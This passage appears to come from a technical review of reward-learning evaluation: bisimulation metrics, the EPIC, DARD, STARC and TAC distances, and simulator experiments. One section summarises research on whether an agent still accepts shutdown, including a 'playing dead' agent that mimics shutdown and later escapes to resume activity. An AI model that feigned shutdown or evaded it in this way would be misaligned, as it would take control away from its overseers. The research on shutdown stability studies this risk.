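Bisimulation requires exact agreement. If door A sticks with probability 0.20 in one hall and 0.21 in another, the halls are not bisimilar, and the relation does not distinguish this small difference from a large one, such as a bricked-up door in one hall. Probabilities estimated from data almost never agree exactly.

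### A distance between states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In the form that later papers use, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW }.

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state probability distributions. It measures how much probability must be moved between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states, and W is the smallest possible total. For instance, suppose trying a sticking door puts the agent in the room with probability 0.8 and in the hall with probability 0.2, while trying a smooth door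 always puts it in the room. Then W is 0.2 times the distance between the hall and the room.

The definition is circular, since W depends on d. Ferns and colleagues start with a distance of zero everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round takes one more step of the future into account. The distances never fall, and they converge to a fixed point, a set of values that the formula leaves unchanged. Ferns and colleagues proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when the fixed-point distance between them is zero.

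The three-state chain takes only two rounds. The agent can go forward, go back or wait, and it earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal, after which nothing more happens. With γ = 0.9, the calculation is as follows.

| Pair of states | Round 1 | Round 2 and after | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and middle | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Middle and goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start and goal | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

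In the first round, only immediate rewards count. Going forward earns 1 from the middle and nothing from the other two states. The second round also counts where each action leads. Going forward leads from the start to the middle and from the middle to the goal. Those two destinations are 1 apart, which adds 0.9 to the distance between the start and the middle.

Ferns and colleagues also proved the property that makes the distance useful for planning:

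|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The optimal value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The formula for d bounds the difference between two states in each part, so d bounds the difference in their optimal values. The bound is exact for two of the pairs in the table and very loose for the third. An agent at the start is one step behind an agent in the middle, which lowers its optimal value by only 0.1, but d treats the reward it misses now and the reward it collects a step later as two differences and adds them.

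### Scoring a learned reward

The two states can belong to different environments. To score a learned reward, one could make two copies of an environment, use the true reward in one and the learned reward in the other, and measure the distance between each state and the same state in the other copy.

Let g be the largest gap between the two expected rewards for any state and action. The distance at the worst state is at least g, because the gap is the first term of the formula. It is at most g/(1 − γ), because both copies have the same dynamics, so no probability mass has to move and a gap of at most g recurs at every step. The distance is therefore zero at every state if and only if the expected rewards agree for every state and action. S′-redistribution preserves expected rewards, so it keeps the distance at zero. For example, rewards of 3 and −1 for the two floors served by the unreliable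 lift are at distance zero from a reward of 1 for each.

Almost nothing else passes. The next table compares the chain's true reward with four others.

| Learned reward in the chain | Same optimal policies? | Distance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward doubled | Yes | 0.9 |
| 1 added to every reward, including after the goal | Yes | 10 |
| Shaped with potentials 0, 5 and 0 | Yes | 47.4 |
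| −1 for entering the goal instead of 1 | No | 1.8 |

Doubling the reward doubles the optimal value, so by the bound on values, the distance between a state and its twin is at least the size of the state's original value. For the shaped reward, the largest distance comes from going back and forth between the start and the middle. Shaping adds 4.5 on the way out and subtracts 5 on the way back, and these amounts cancel in the discounted return. The distance uses absolute values, so each lap contributes 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and the discounted total over all laps is 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47.4.

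This distance is close to useless as a score for learned rewards. The only harmful reward in the table keeps the agent away from the goal forever, yet its distance is 1/26 that of the harmless shaped reward. Standardising both rewards first, as STARC does, would stop the distance from penalising harmless differences in shaping and scale.

A small distance does guarantee a small loss. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves a bound on how much a policy can lose when it moves from one environment to another. Applied to the two copies, it limits the regret to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between twins. A simpler argument uses g, the largest gap between the two rewards. No policy's return can differ between the rewards by more than g/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2g/(1 − γ). This bound is at least as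 tight, because the largest distance is never less than g. When two rewards share one environment, the largest gap therefore gives this guarantee without the need to compute a bisimulation.

The distance is more useful when the two descriptions use different states. Suppose the learner's model calls the rooms 1, 2 and 3, or contains a thousand camera views of the same hall. If the rewards and probabilities correspond, each state is at distance zero from its counterpart. Function identity cannot be checked here without a mapping between the two sets of states. Bisimulation is stricter than behavioural equivalence because it distinguishes rewards that differ only in scale, an added constant or shaping. It is looser than function identity because it allows renamed and duplicated states, and rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution.

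Bisimulation distance still depends on the names of actions. In an example from Castro, an agent in either of two states can earn a reward of K at every step, but it needs action a in one state and action b in the other. With γ at 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K, yet the distance between them is also 10K. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden removed this dependence in 2009 with lax bisimulation, which pairs each action with the most similar action in the other state. Tao and colleagues extend lax bisimulation to pairs of environments.

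Allowing actions with different names to be matched is dangerous when judging an objective. Suppose the true reward in the robot's hall is 10, 6 and 1 for rooms A, B and C, and the learned reward is 1, 6 and 10. Lax bisimulation pairs "try door A" in one copy with "try door C" in the other, so the distance between the two halls is zero. Yet a robot following the learned reward would go to room C, which the user likes least. If actions can be matched only with actions of the same name, the distance is 8.8.

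Tao and colleagues do not score learned rewards in this way, and neither does *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes closest. It describes a method that adjusts a model to minimise its bisimulation distance from a target process. In one application, the target is an expert's behaviour, and the method adjusts a policy until the states it visits resemble the expert's, without using the expert's actions. This compares learned behaviour with intended behaviour and leaves out the expert's reward.

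### Following a single policy

The ordinary distance takes the maximum over all actions, including terrible ones that no sensible agent would choose. Castro calls this pessimism and proposes an on-policy version:

dπ(s, t) = |Rπ(s) − Rπ(t)| + γWπ.

Here Rπ(s) is the average reward in state s when the agent follows policy π, and Wπ compares the next states that π leads to. The distance bounds the difference between the two states' values under π, just as the ordinary distance does for optimal values. It also avoids having to match action names.

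Like a rollout, the on-policy distance contains no information about actions the policy never takes. The learned reward that confuses rooms B and C gives 10, 1 and 6 where the true values are 10, 6 and 1. The ordinary distance between the two halls is 4.9, because the expected rewards for trying door B differ by 4. For a robot that always tries door A, the on-policy distance is zero. It would still be zero if the learned reward for room C were 100, even though further training on that reward would send the robot there. So two rewards can have an on-policy distance of zero and still have different optimal policies.

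Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the on-policy distance between two states can be zero even though the policy acts differently in them. In one state of their example, the policy picks at random between an action that earns 0 and an action that earns 1. In another, it picks at random between the same zero-reward action and a different action that earns 1. The average reward is one half in both states, and the on-policy distance between them is zero. Their revised distance takes the difference in reward for every pair of actions before averaging, which puts the two states 0.59 apart if γ is 0.9. Oddly, it also gives a state a positive distance from itself if the policy there chooses at random between different rewards.

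### Distances between whole environments

Before 2025, several researchers had extended Ferns and colleagues' formula to compare states across two environments, mainly to predict whether a policy trained in one would work in the other. Tao and colleagues supplied the missing proofs. They showed that their generalised metric is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two states is never greater than the sum of their distances to a state in a third environment. If two environments have the same states, the distance between a state in one and the same state in the other has an upper bound that depends only on the differences in rewards and transition probabilities.

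An attempt at door A has an expected reward of 8 in the hall with sticking doors and 10 in the hall with smooth ones. There is also a 0.2 chance that the robot in the first hall is still outside when the robot in the second has gone in, and the distance between an outside robot and an inside one is 9.76. The distance between the halls is therefore 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 9.76, or 3.76. The optimal values differ by only 0.24, because the robot with the sticking door usually gets its reward a little later. If the doors in both halls stick, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.21, the distance falls to 0.23. The metric can therefore show that two halls differ only slightly, which the exact relation cannot.

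Calo and colleagues describe the same quantity as an optimal transport problem between two processes, each with a fixed policy. One runs the processes side by side and adds up the differences between their rewards at every step, discounting later ones. One may also choose how their chance events are correlated, provided that each process keeps its own probabilities and neither depends on the other's future. The distance is the smallest expected total. For two identical sticking doors, the total is smallest when they stick at the same moments, which makes it zero. If they stuck independently, one robot would sometimes be inside while the other was still in the hall, and the total would be above zero even though the doors are identical.

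On this reading, an algorithm can estimate the distance from recorded transitions without knowing their probabilities. Calo and colleagues derive an exact formula for how the distance changes as one adjusts the model, and they use it to compress state spaces, fit models and imitate experts.

For moving a policy between environments, Tao and colleagues match each state of the target with a state of the source and let the agent act as it would in the match. They proved that

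loss in target ≤ 2D/(1 − γ) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × loss in source,

where D is the largest distance between a target state and its match, and each loss is the worst over all starting states. At a γ of 0.9 the two multipliers are 20 and 19. For the two halls the bound allows a loss of 75, when the best possible return is 10 and the true loss is zero, since trying door A is optimal in both.

In tests on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, an earlier measure by Song and colleagues failed to bound the real loss, while the new bound always held. Estimating the distance reliably can take a lot of data. For 20 states, rewards that differ by at most 1 and γ at 0.9, by Tao and colleagues' formula it takes about 600 million samples of each state-action pair to get within 0.1 of the true distance with 95 per cent confidence. This worst-case figure grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

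### Whether an agent still shuts down

A distance between environments can also support claims about safety. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

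Suppose that, in the test environment, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues measure how far a second environment is from the first by pairing each state in either environment with the nearest state in the other and taking the largest distance between paired states. They prove that there is some threshold δ such that, if the second environment is closer than δ to the first, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the second environment reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem also requires that no other state of the second environment be within √δ of the safe states.

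Because the distance accounts for both rewards and transitions, the theorem applies to an agent whose reward is slightly wrong, as long as the error stays below the threshold. The theorem usually wouldn't cover a shaped or doubled reward, even though neither change affects when an optimal agent shuts down.

The condition about isolation rules out what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. In their counterexample, a new state looks almost exactly like shutdown, but one action gives the agent a tiny chance of escape at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, γ is 0.9, and the state it escapes to is 10 away from shutdown, then the imitation is only about 0.1 away from real shutdown, because discounting gives almost no weight to a distant escape. The agent stays put for a thousand steps on average and then resumes its activities. Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms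 that played dead in experiments on simulated evolution. Their construction also reroutes every transition that used to lead to shutdown, so the agent could not shut down even if it tried. It therefore resembles a broken off switch as much as a deceptive agent, but the off switch could break in this way with only a small change in the distance between the environments.

Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Gunter and colleagues warn that the threshold may be extremely small, and that an agent may resist for a while before it shuts down. Their definition of safety is also easy to satisfy. If every action carries a 1-in-N chance of shutdown, even an agent that does its best to avoid shutdown will shut down within N steps on average. The theorem also assumes that someone knows, at least approximately, the reward the agent is optimising, so it gives no guarantee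 about an agent that has learned some other objective.

The bisimulation distance takes too long to compute for large state spaces, so Gunter and colleagues' analysis of language models instead uses the distance between two inputs in the model's internal representation.

### What a learned representation keeps

Most recent work uses bisimulation to train encoders, neural networks that turn an observation such as a camera image into a short list of numbers. Training pushes the distance between two encodings towards the bisimulation distance between the observations. Observations that differ only in an irrelevant background should then receive the same encoding, and the agent should handle new backgrounds better.

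In theory, the exact distance between two such views is zero when the background neither affects the reward nor interacts with the rest of the state. But practical methods can't compute the exact distance, and usually approximate the on-policy version or a related distance. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, show that the on-policy distance does not always remove noise, even when the policy is optimal. An optimal policy may still react to the background when several actions are equally good.

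Luo and colleagues tested five methods and two baselines on 34 simulated control tasks with various kinds of distraction, for a total of 370 combinations. They measured both how well each encoder removed noise and how well the agent performed. SimSR did best when the agent received numerical readings, and RAP did best with images. Both baselines were strong, though neither uses a bisimulation distance. One of them, DeepMDP, trains its encoder to predict the next reward and its own next encoding. After Luo and colleagues added a standard step that rescales the encoder's output, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR. On one hard task, turning a spinner with a robot finger, the added step raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, compared with 885 for SimSR.

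They then trained separate encoders on the bisimulation loss alone. These encoders removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next encoding, and adding the bisimulation loss to the prediction loss generally didn't help. Much of the success that earlier papers credited to bisimulation therefore seems to come from largely unrelated parts of the method.

Every method struggled when the unfamiliar backgrounds were still images. Coloured videos caused a larger drop in performance than the greyscale videos common in earlier studies. Even a plain reinforcement-learning agent lost little performance with greyscale videos, so good results in those studies are weak evidence that a bisimulation loss helps with unfamiliar input.

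Even a perfect bisimulation encoder might fail when the reward changes. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that bisimulation can discard features that the agent controls, or that affect what it can do, if the training reward does not depend on them.

Suppose the hall has a lamp that the robot can switch on and off. The lamp affects neither the doors nor the rewards, so the hall with the lamp on is bisimilar to the hall with the lamp off, and the encoder gives both the same numbers. Then builders add room D, a photographic darkroom. Entering it is worth 20 if the lamp is off and −20 if it is on, because light from the hall ruins the film. Adding this room increases the distance between the two existing states of the hall from zero to 39.

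A robot that can see the lamp switches it off if necessary and enters D, for an expected return of 19.5 or 17.6 depending on whether the lamp was already off. A robot with the old encoder can't tell whether the lamp is on, so it doesn't know what pressing the switch would do. If both states are equally likely, entering D is worth nothing on average, and the robot's best option is to go to room A for 9.76. Giving it the correct reward for D would not help, because a policy that uses the old encoding must act the same way in both states. Someone would have to retrain the encoder. A reward model computed from that encoding has the same defect, because it can't learn two different values for one input, however much new data about D it is given.

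Bastankhah and colleagues propose training the encoder without any reward. Their agent learns behaviours whose outcomes are as easy to tell apart as possible, and the encoder keeps whatever helps identify which behaviour led to a given state. It would keep the lamp, since the robot can change it, and drop background noise that has no effect on what the robot can do. In a simulated maze with added noise, they recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from the encoding.

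They proved that such an encoder keeps every feature relevant to control if those features change deterministically and any two of their possible settings can be reached from a common starting point in the same fixed number of steps. The guarantee does not cover a hall with sticking doors, which does not meet the first condition. The encoder might still keep everything that matters there, but Bastankhah and colleagues describe an environment with chance events in which their method loses a relevant feature.

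## Experiments in simulated environments with a known true reward

In a simulator, researchers can write the true reward themselves. They generate demonstrations, comparisons or labels from it, train a reward model on those data, and measure the distance between the learned and true rewards. They can also train a new policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one to find the regret. They can then check whether a small distance goes with low regret in practice, where the exact conditions of the proofs rarely hold.

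### EPIC in grids and mazes

Gleave and colleagues began with hand-written rewards on a three-by-three grid. A sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere, looks quite different from a shaped and rescaled version of itself, but the EPIC distance between them is 0. The EPIC distance between two other rewards, Path and Cliff, is 0.27, although policies trained on them behave alike unless the floor is slippery.

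In another test, a point accelerates left or right along a line and has to reach the middle. The EPIC distance between a sparse reward and its shaped version was less than 0.001. ERC and NPEC, two simpler distances, did badly. ERC gave 0.56 because runs began in different places, and NPEC gave 0.58 because its approximation was poor. A rough EPIC estimate for 25 pairs of rewards took 17 seconds, while training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours.

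The main experiment used PointMaze, in which a point must go round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward. One learned from numerical reward labels (regression) and one from comparisons. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward network to score an expert's moves above a policy's while training the policy to raise its own score. One AIRL reward depended only on states, and the other on states and actions.

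They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy copied from the first maze would run into it. For EPIC's coverage distribution, they tried transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. In the table, returns closer to zero are better. The last row shows a reward they designed to defeat their own method.

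| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
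| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances corresponded to high returns in both mazes, and the order of the distances was the same under all three coverage distributions. Distance and regret also rose and fell together during reward model training.

The results from the maze with the moved wall are weaker evidence than they seem, because every reward that failed there had already failed in the original maze. Training a fresh policy in the original maze would therefore have exposed the same bad rewards. The experiment supports using EPIC in place of that training, but it doesn't show that EPIC reveals errors that the training wouldn't.

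In the second maze, policies trained on the comparison reward earned higher returns than policies trained on the true reward. No policy can beat an optimal one, so training on the true reward must not have found an optimal policy. A test based only on returns would have scored the true reward lower than the comparison reward.

Testing only the policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards would have missed the problem with those rewards. These policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as training on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did five or six times worse. The maze was the same in both cases, and only the frequency of the transitions had changed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the accompanying policy made, but not for the different moves of a policy that starts from scratch.

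### Mirage

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The spot is on the other side of the wall from the agent's starting point, far from both that point and the expert's route.

On the expert's transitions, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward is 0.00005. The true reward's estimated distance from itself is also 0.00005, because of a small estimation error, so Mirage looks perfect on these data. On transitions from random actions, Mirage's distance is 0.017, half that of the best learned reward. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, because random runs seldom come near the mirage. On transitions from a mixture of expert and random moves, the distance rises to 0.397, because the expert moves take the point round the wall and the random moves make it wander off the path to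 the goal and into the mirage.

A policy trained on Mirage has a return of −30.4, about as low as the return from the worst AIRL reward. Training leads the agent to the one place the expert's data leave out. EPIC's regret bound still holds, but it is useless here because its factor K must be enormous when the coverage distribution gives almost no weight to transitions the trained policy makes constantly. ERC and NPEC did not detect the flaw in Mirage on the same data.

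Gleave and colleagues conclude that the coverage distribution should be broad but plausible. They also tested deliberately bad distributions. When they confined the data to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from about 0.03 to 0.705, close to the value for an unrelated reward, while Mirage's fell to 0.00003. When they drew positions and next positions independently, most of the weight was on impossible jumps, and Mirage again looked perfect. They write that only one of four such distributions changed EPIC's ordering of the learned rewards, but in their table two did.

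The mixture of expert and random policies worked because the maze is small. Gleave and colleagues also knew where the mirage was, so they could tell that the mixture had reached it. In a larger environment there may be many places that neither policy reaches, and an evaluator could not tell from the data that they had been missed.

### Impossible and missing transitions

Wulfe and colleagues tested how much EPIC's use of impossible transitions matters by writing a reward that matches a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returns random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on this reward did as well as those trained on the true reward. In two simulated environments, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD, and 0.64 and 0.53 under EPIC.

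The environments were Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target. The next table gives results for learned rewards, with transitions from random actions. Higher returns are better.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls: true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls: regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
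| Bouncing Balls: comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rated two good rewards as nearly unrelated to the true one. Wulfe and colleagues confirmed the cause by training another model on the same sort of impossible transitions that EPIC uses, which brought the regression reward's EPIC distance down from 0.690 to 0.014. They had, however, chosen the network's inputs in this environment to bring the problem out. (The learned rewards beat the true one here because Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression model on a shaped version of it, which is easier for an agent to learn from.)

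In Reacher, EPIC rated the bad reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the good one was, though the gap is within the noise. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances are hard to interpret as amounts of harm. A reward at a distance of 0.064 reduced the agent's return by more than half in Reacher, while one at 0.110 did not reduce it in Bouncing Balls.

DARD did worse than EPIC in PointMaze, where the short time steps make DARD unreliable. It gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016.

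Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on distance to the target, size of movement and a bonus for arriving. Rewards with a small DARD distance to the true reward generally led to high returns. Some of the exceptions were due to policy training. When nearly all of the reward was in the arrival bonus, the agent rarely found it, so the return was low even though the reward was close to the true one. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expect such agents to do well after longer training.

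A dynamics model can obscure a difference between two rewards as effectively as a narrow data set can. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model learned from traffic in which collisions are rare. If neither the model nor the data contain a collision, DARD will treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent.

Missing transitions cause another problem when an evaluator has recorded rewards but no reward function to query. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a state and a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect on EPIC in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They added random shaping 1,000 times to a constant reward on eight states and computed EPIC's canonical form for one transition. The result should always be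 0, and it was when all transitions were present. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

Their distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the formula, mostly over transitions that follow one another in the data, so that more of the shaping cancels. They tested it in 20-by-20 grids by sampling a reward and a shaped copy of it, which should have a distance of 0. SRRD approached 0 with the least data. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping.

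In a second experiment, a classifier tried to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar rewards with known origins. The seven domains included the computer game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. The lead was larger where Nyanhongo and colleagues had added shaping by hand. In the grid, for example, SRRD reached 75.8 per cent on hand-written rewards, compared with 69.3 for EPIC, but with AIRL rewards the figures were 86.2 and 84.9. These results show SRRD's advantage in recognising rewards that belong together, but neither experiment measured regret, so they do not show how well SRRD predicts the harm from a wrong reward.

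### Correlation with regret

Skalse and colleagues used many small random environments instead of a few mazes. Each had 32 states and 4 actions, few enough to compute optimal policies directly, so regret could be calculated without errors from failed training. They tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards and calculated how well each distance correlated with regret.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
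|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, Euclidean norm | 0.856 |
| The same, with a norm that sums absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form, with norms based on the largest single value | 0.052 |

The last row shows how much the choice of norm matters. With a norm based on the largest value, a single transition can determine the result, however rarely it occurs. But Skalse and colleagues paired STARC's and EPIC's canonical forms with 42 combinations of norm and distance, and STARC's did better in 40.

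The comparison favours STARC, though, because the experiment measured regret in the same environment whose dynamics were used to compute the STARC distance. EPIC is meant for dynamics that may change, but this experiment kept them fixed. DARD also uses the dynamics but did no better than EPIC, which suggests that STARC benefits from removing S′-redistribution, which DARD leaves in. Another version that removes only shaping seemed to do as well as full STARC when its norm excluded impossible transitions.

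Random rewards also differ from learned ones because two random rewards disagree everywhere, while a learned reward is usually accurate on common transitions and wrong on rare ones. A high correlation over random pairs is therefore weak evidence about a reward like Mirage.

STARC was harder to estimate in Reacher, where states are continuous and the distance has to be computed from samples. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others. They did not halve the distance here, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

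| Compared with the true reward | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | not given | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 if unrelated | 1.38 |
| Opposite reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but a reward that is equivalent to the true one appears to be nearly halfway to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which they say inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the opposite reward is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would weaken the relation between them and pull every estimate towards 1.41, which is consistent with both the high estimate for the equivalent reward and the low one for the opposite reward. Whichever explanation is right, these estimates can help to rank candidates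 but can't be used in a regret bound.

The noise is related to an objection from Nyanhongo and colleagues. STARC's usual canonical form needs the value function of some policy, which a neural network has to approximate in a large environment. They argue that this approximation can take as much computation as learning a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues describe STARC distances as taking little computation, which is true in a 32-state environment.

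### Good policies from distant rewards

By 2026, EPIC had become a common way to evaluate learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies reward models that judge camera images, reports EPIC distances alongside the learning curves of trained policies. Fine-tuning reduced the distance in every environment, which the paper presents as evidence that the reward itself improved. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predicted rewards in a benchmark covering five domains.

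However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relation between EPIC distance and success. It compares four methods that write a reward function, train a policy on it and use the result to revise the reward. The policies improved over successive rounds, but the rewards came no closer to the benchmark's own. If closer rewards produced better policies, the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score would be clearly negative. It was −0.08 across a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 across a set of simulated walking and control tasks.

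This doesn't refute the regret bound, which allows a distant reward to produce good behaviour. The measured distances also covered a narrow range. On the robot-arm tasks, the methods' rewards were all about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so EPIC did distinguish sensible rewards from random ones. The test also used only 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, whereas Gleave and colleagues had used 32,768 and had shown with Mirage that a competent policy's data can hide differences between rewards. Still, EPIC would not have helped an engineer choose among several reasonable rewards here.

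*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a useful reward can be far from the true one. A Reacher arm can often touch the same point with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on the fingertip, but rewards learned from demonstrations of a single style also penalise the other bend, and their EPIC distances from the true reward were high. Taking the larger of the styles' rewards at each step lowered the distance, because either bend then counted as good.

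### Ranking trajectories instead of training policies

Some researchers now check whether a learned reward ranks whole trajectories correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient or TAC. It takes pairs of trajectories and asks which one has the higher return under each reward, or which one a person prefers. In the notation of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026),

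TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q the number on which they disagree, and X₀ and Y₀ the numbers of pairs tied in only one ranking. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. In the robot's hall, suppose the three trajectories enter rooms A, B and C at the first attempt. The true rewards are 10, 6 and 1 and the learned ones 10, 1 and 6. The rankings agree on A against B and A against C but not on B against C, so the TAC is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

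Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on this score for their simulators of pandemics, diabetes and motorway traffic. A run of the diabetes simulator lasts 5,760 steps, so training even one policy takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal policy is infeasible. They also argue that the score is more informative than a trained policy's return because it covers the whole range of trajectories, not only those the learned reward ranks highest.

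In the diabetes simulator, a language model given a detailed description of the objective wrote a reward function with an average TAC of 0.21. The paper's own method used the same description to have a language model compare imagined trajectories, and the reward learned from those comparisons reached 0.84. Asking a model to write the reward function directly also gave erratic results, scoring 1.00 for one objective in the traffic simulator and 0.17 for another.

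A ranking of single trajectories, like the answers of a perfect judge, doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are, so a reward with a TAC of 1 can still make an agent take a bad gamble. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare single trajectories. The original definition of TAC avoids this problem by allowing comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories, so one can compare a whole gamble with a safe action.

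Their 500 trajectories come from successive stages of training on the true reward, which raises the same problem as with Mirage. The set includes both clumsy and skilful attempts at the right objective, but may not include the behaviour of an agent that has exploited the learned reward's mistakes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead calculates TAC on trajectories encountered during training with learned rewards. Five methods scored from about 0 to 0.88 on three simulated movement tasks, and no method was best on all three. The method with the highest score, 0.88 for making a two-legged figure run, scored only 0.35 for making a humanoid stand.

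### What small environments leave out

A failure in a small environment is good evidence that a method needs further conditions to be safe. Mirage shows that a near-zero distance on an expert's data guarantees nothing about a newly trained policy, and a larger environment would not change that. Successes are harder to generalize to larger environments. An environment with 32 states and 4 actions has 4,096 conceivable transitions, and a computer can check them all. The pandemic simulator describes each state with 312 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹⁴ states, so any data set would cover a negligible part of them.

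The simulated people also give more reliable feedback than real ones. In the PointMaze tests, the comparisons and labels came from the true reward, so the experiments provide little evidence about the damage from a wrong model of human choice. They also don't test every kind of distribution shift. Moving the wall changed the dynamics, while the AIRL and Mirage results came from a change in which transitions the agent met. No experiment added anything like a new room D, with features absent from all the training data.

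Finally, the true reward must be available during the test. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends reward distances for offline evaluation on data sets that contain true rewards.

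## Tests of language-model reward models on unfamiliar text

Developers of language models cannot measure a reward model's distance from the true reward or calculate regret exactly, because nobody can write down the true reward for a good answer to every question a user might ask. Instead, they hold back some of the pairs of answers that people have compared, and measure how often the trained reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. This held-out accuracy is a behavioural standard, since it requires only that the model make the same choices as people on pairs like those it learned from.

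### What comparisons between answers determine

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers y⁺. If y⁺ scores 2 and y⁻ scores 1, −log P is 0.31, and swapping the scores raises it to 1.31. The strength of the adjustment to each pair's scores is proportional to 1 − P, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence.

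*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons as logistic regression on differences in reward. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so adding any number c(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves every predicted probability unchanged. This number can differ from prompt to prompt, and the data do not determine it.

This freedom does no harm when answers to one prompt compete with each other. Developers usually train the policy to maximise the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref, which is the language model as it was before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

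π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

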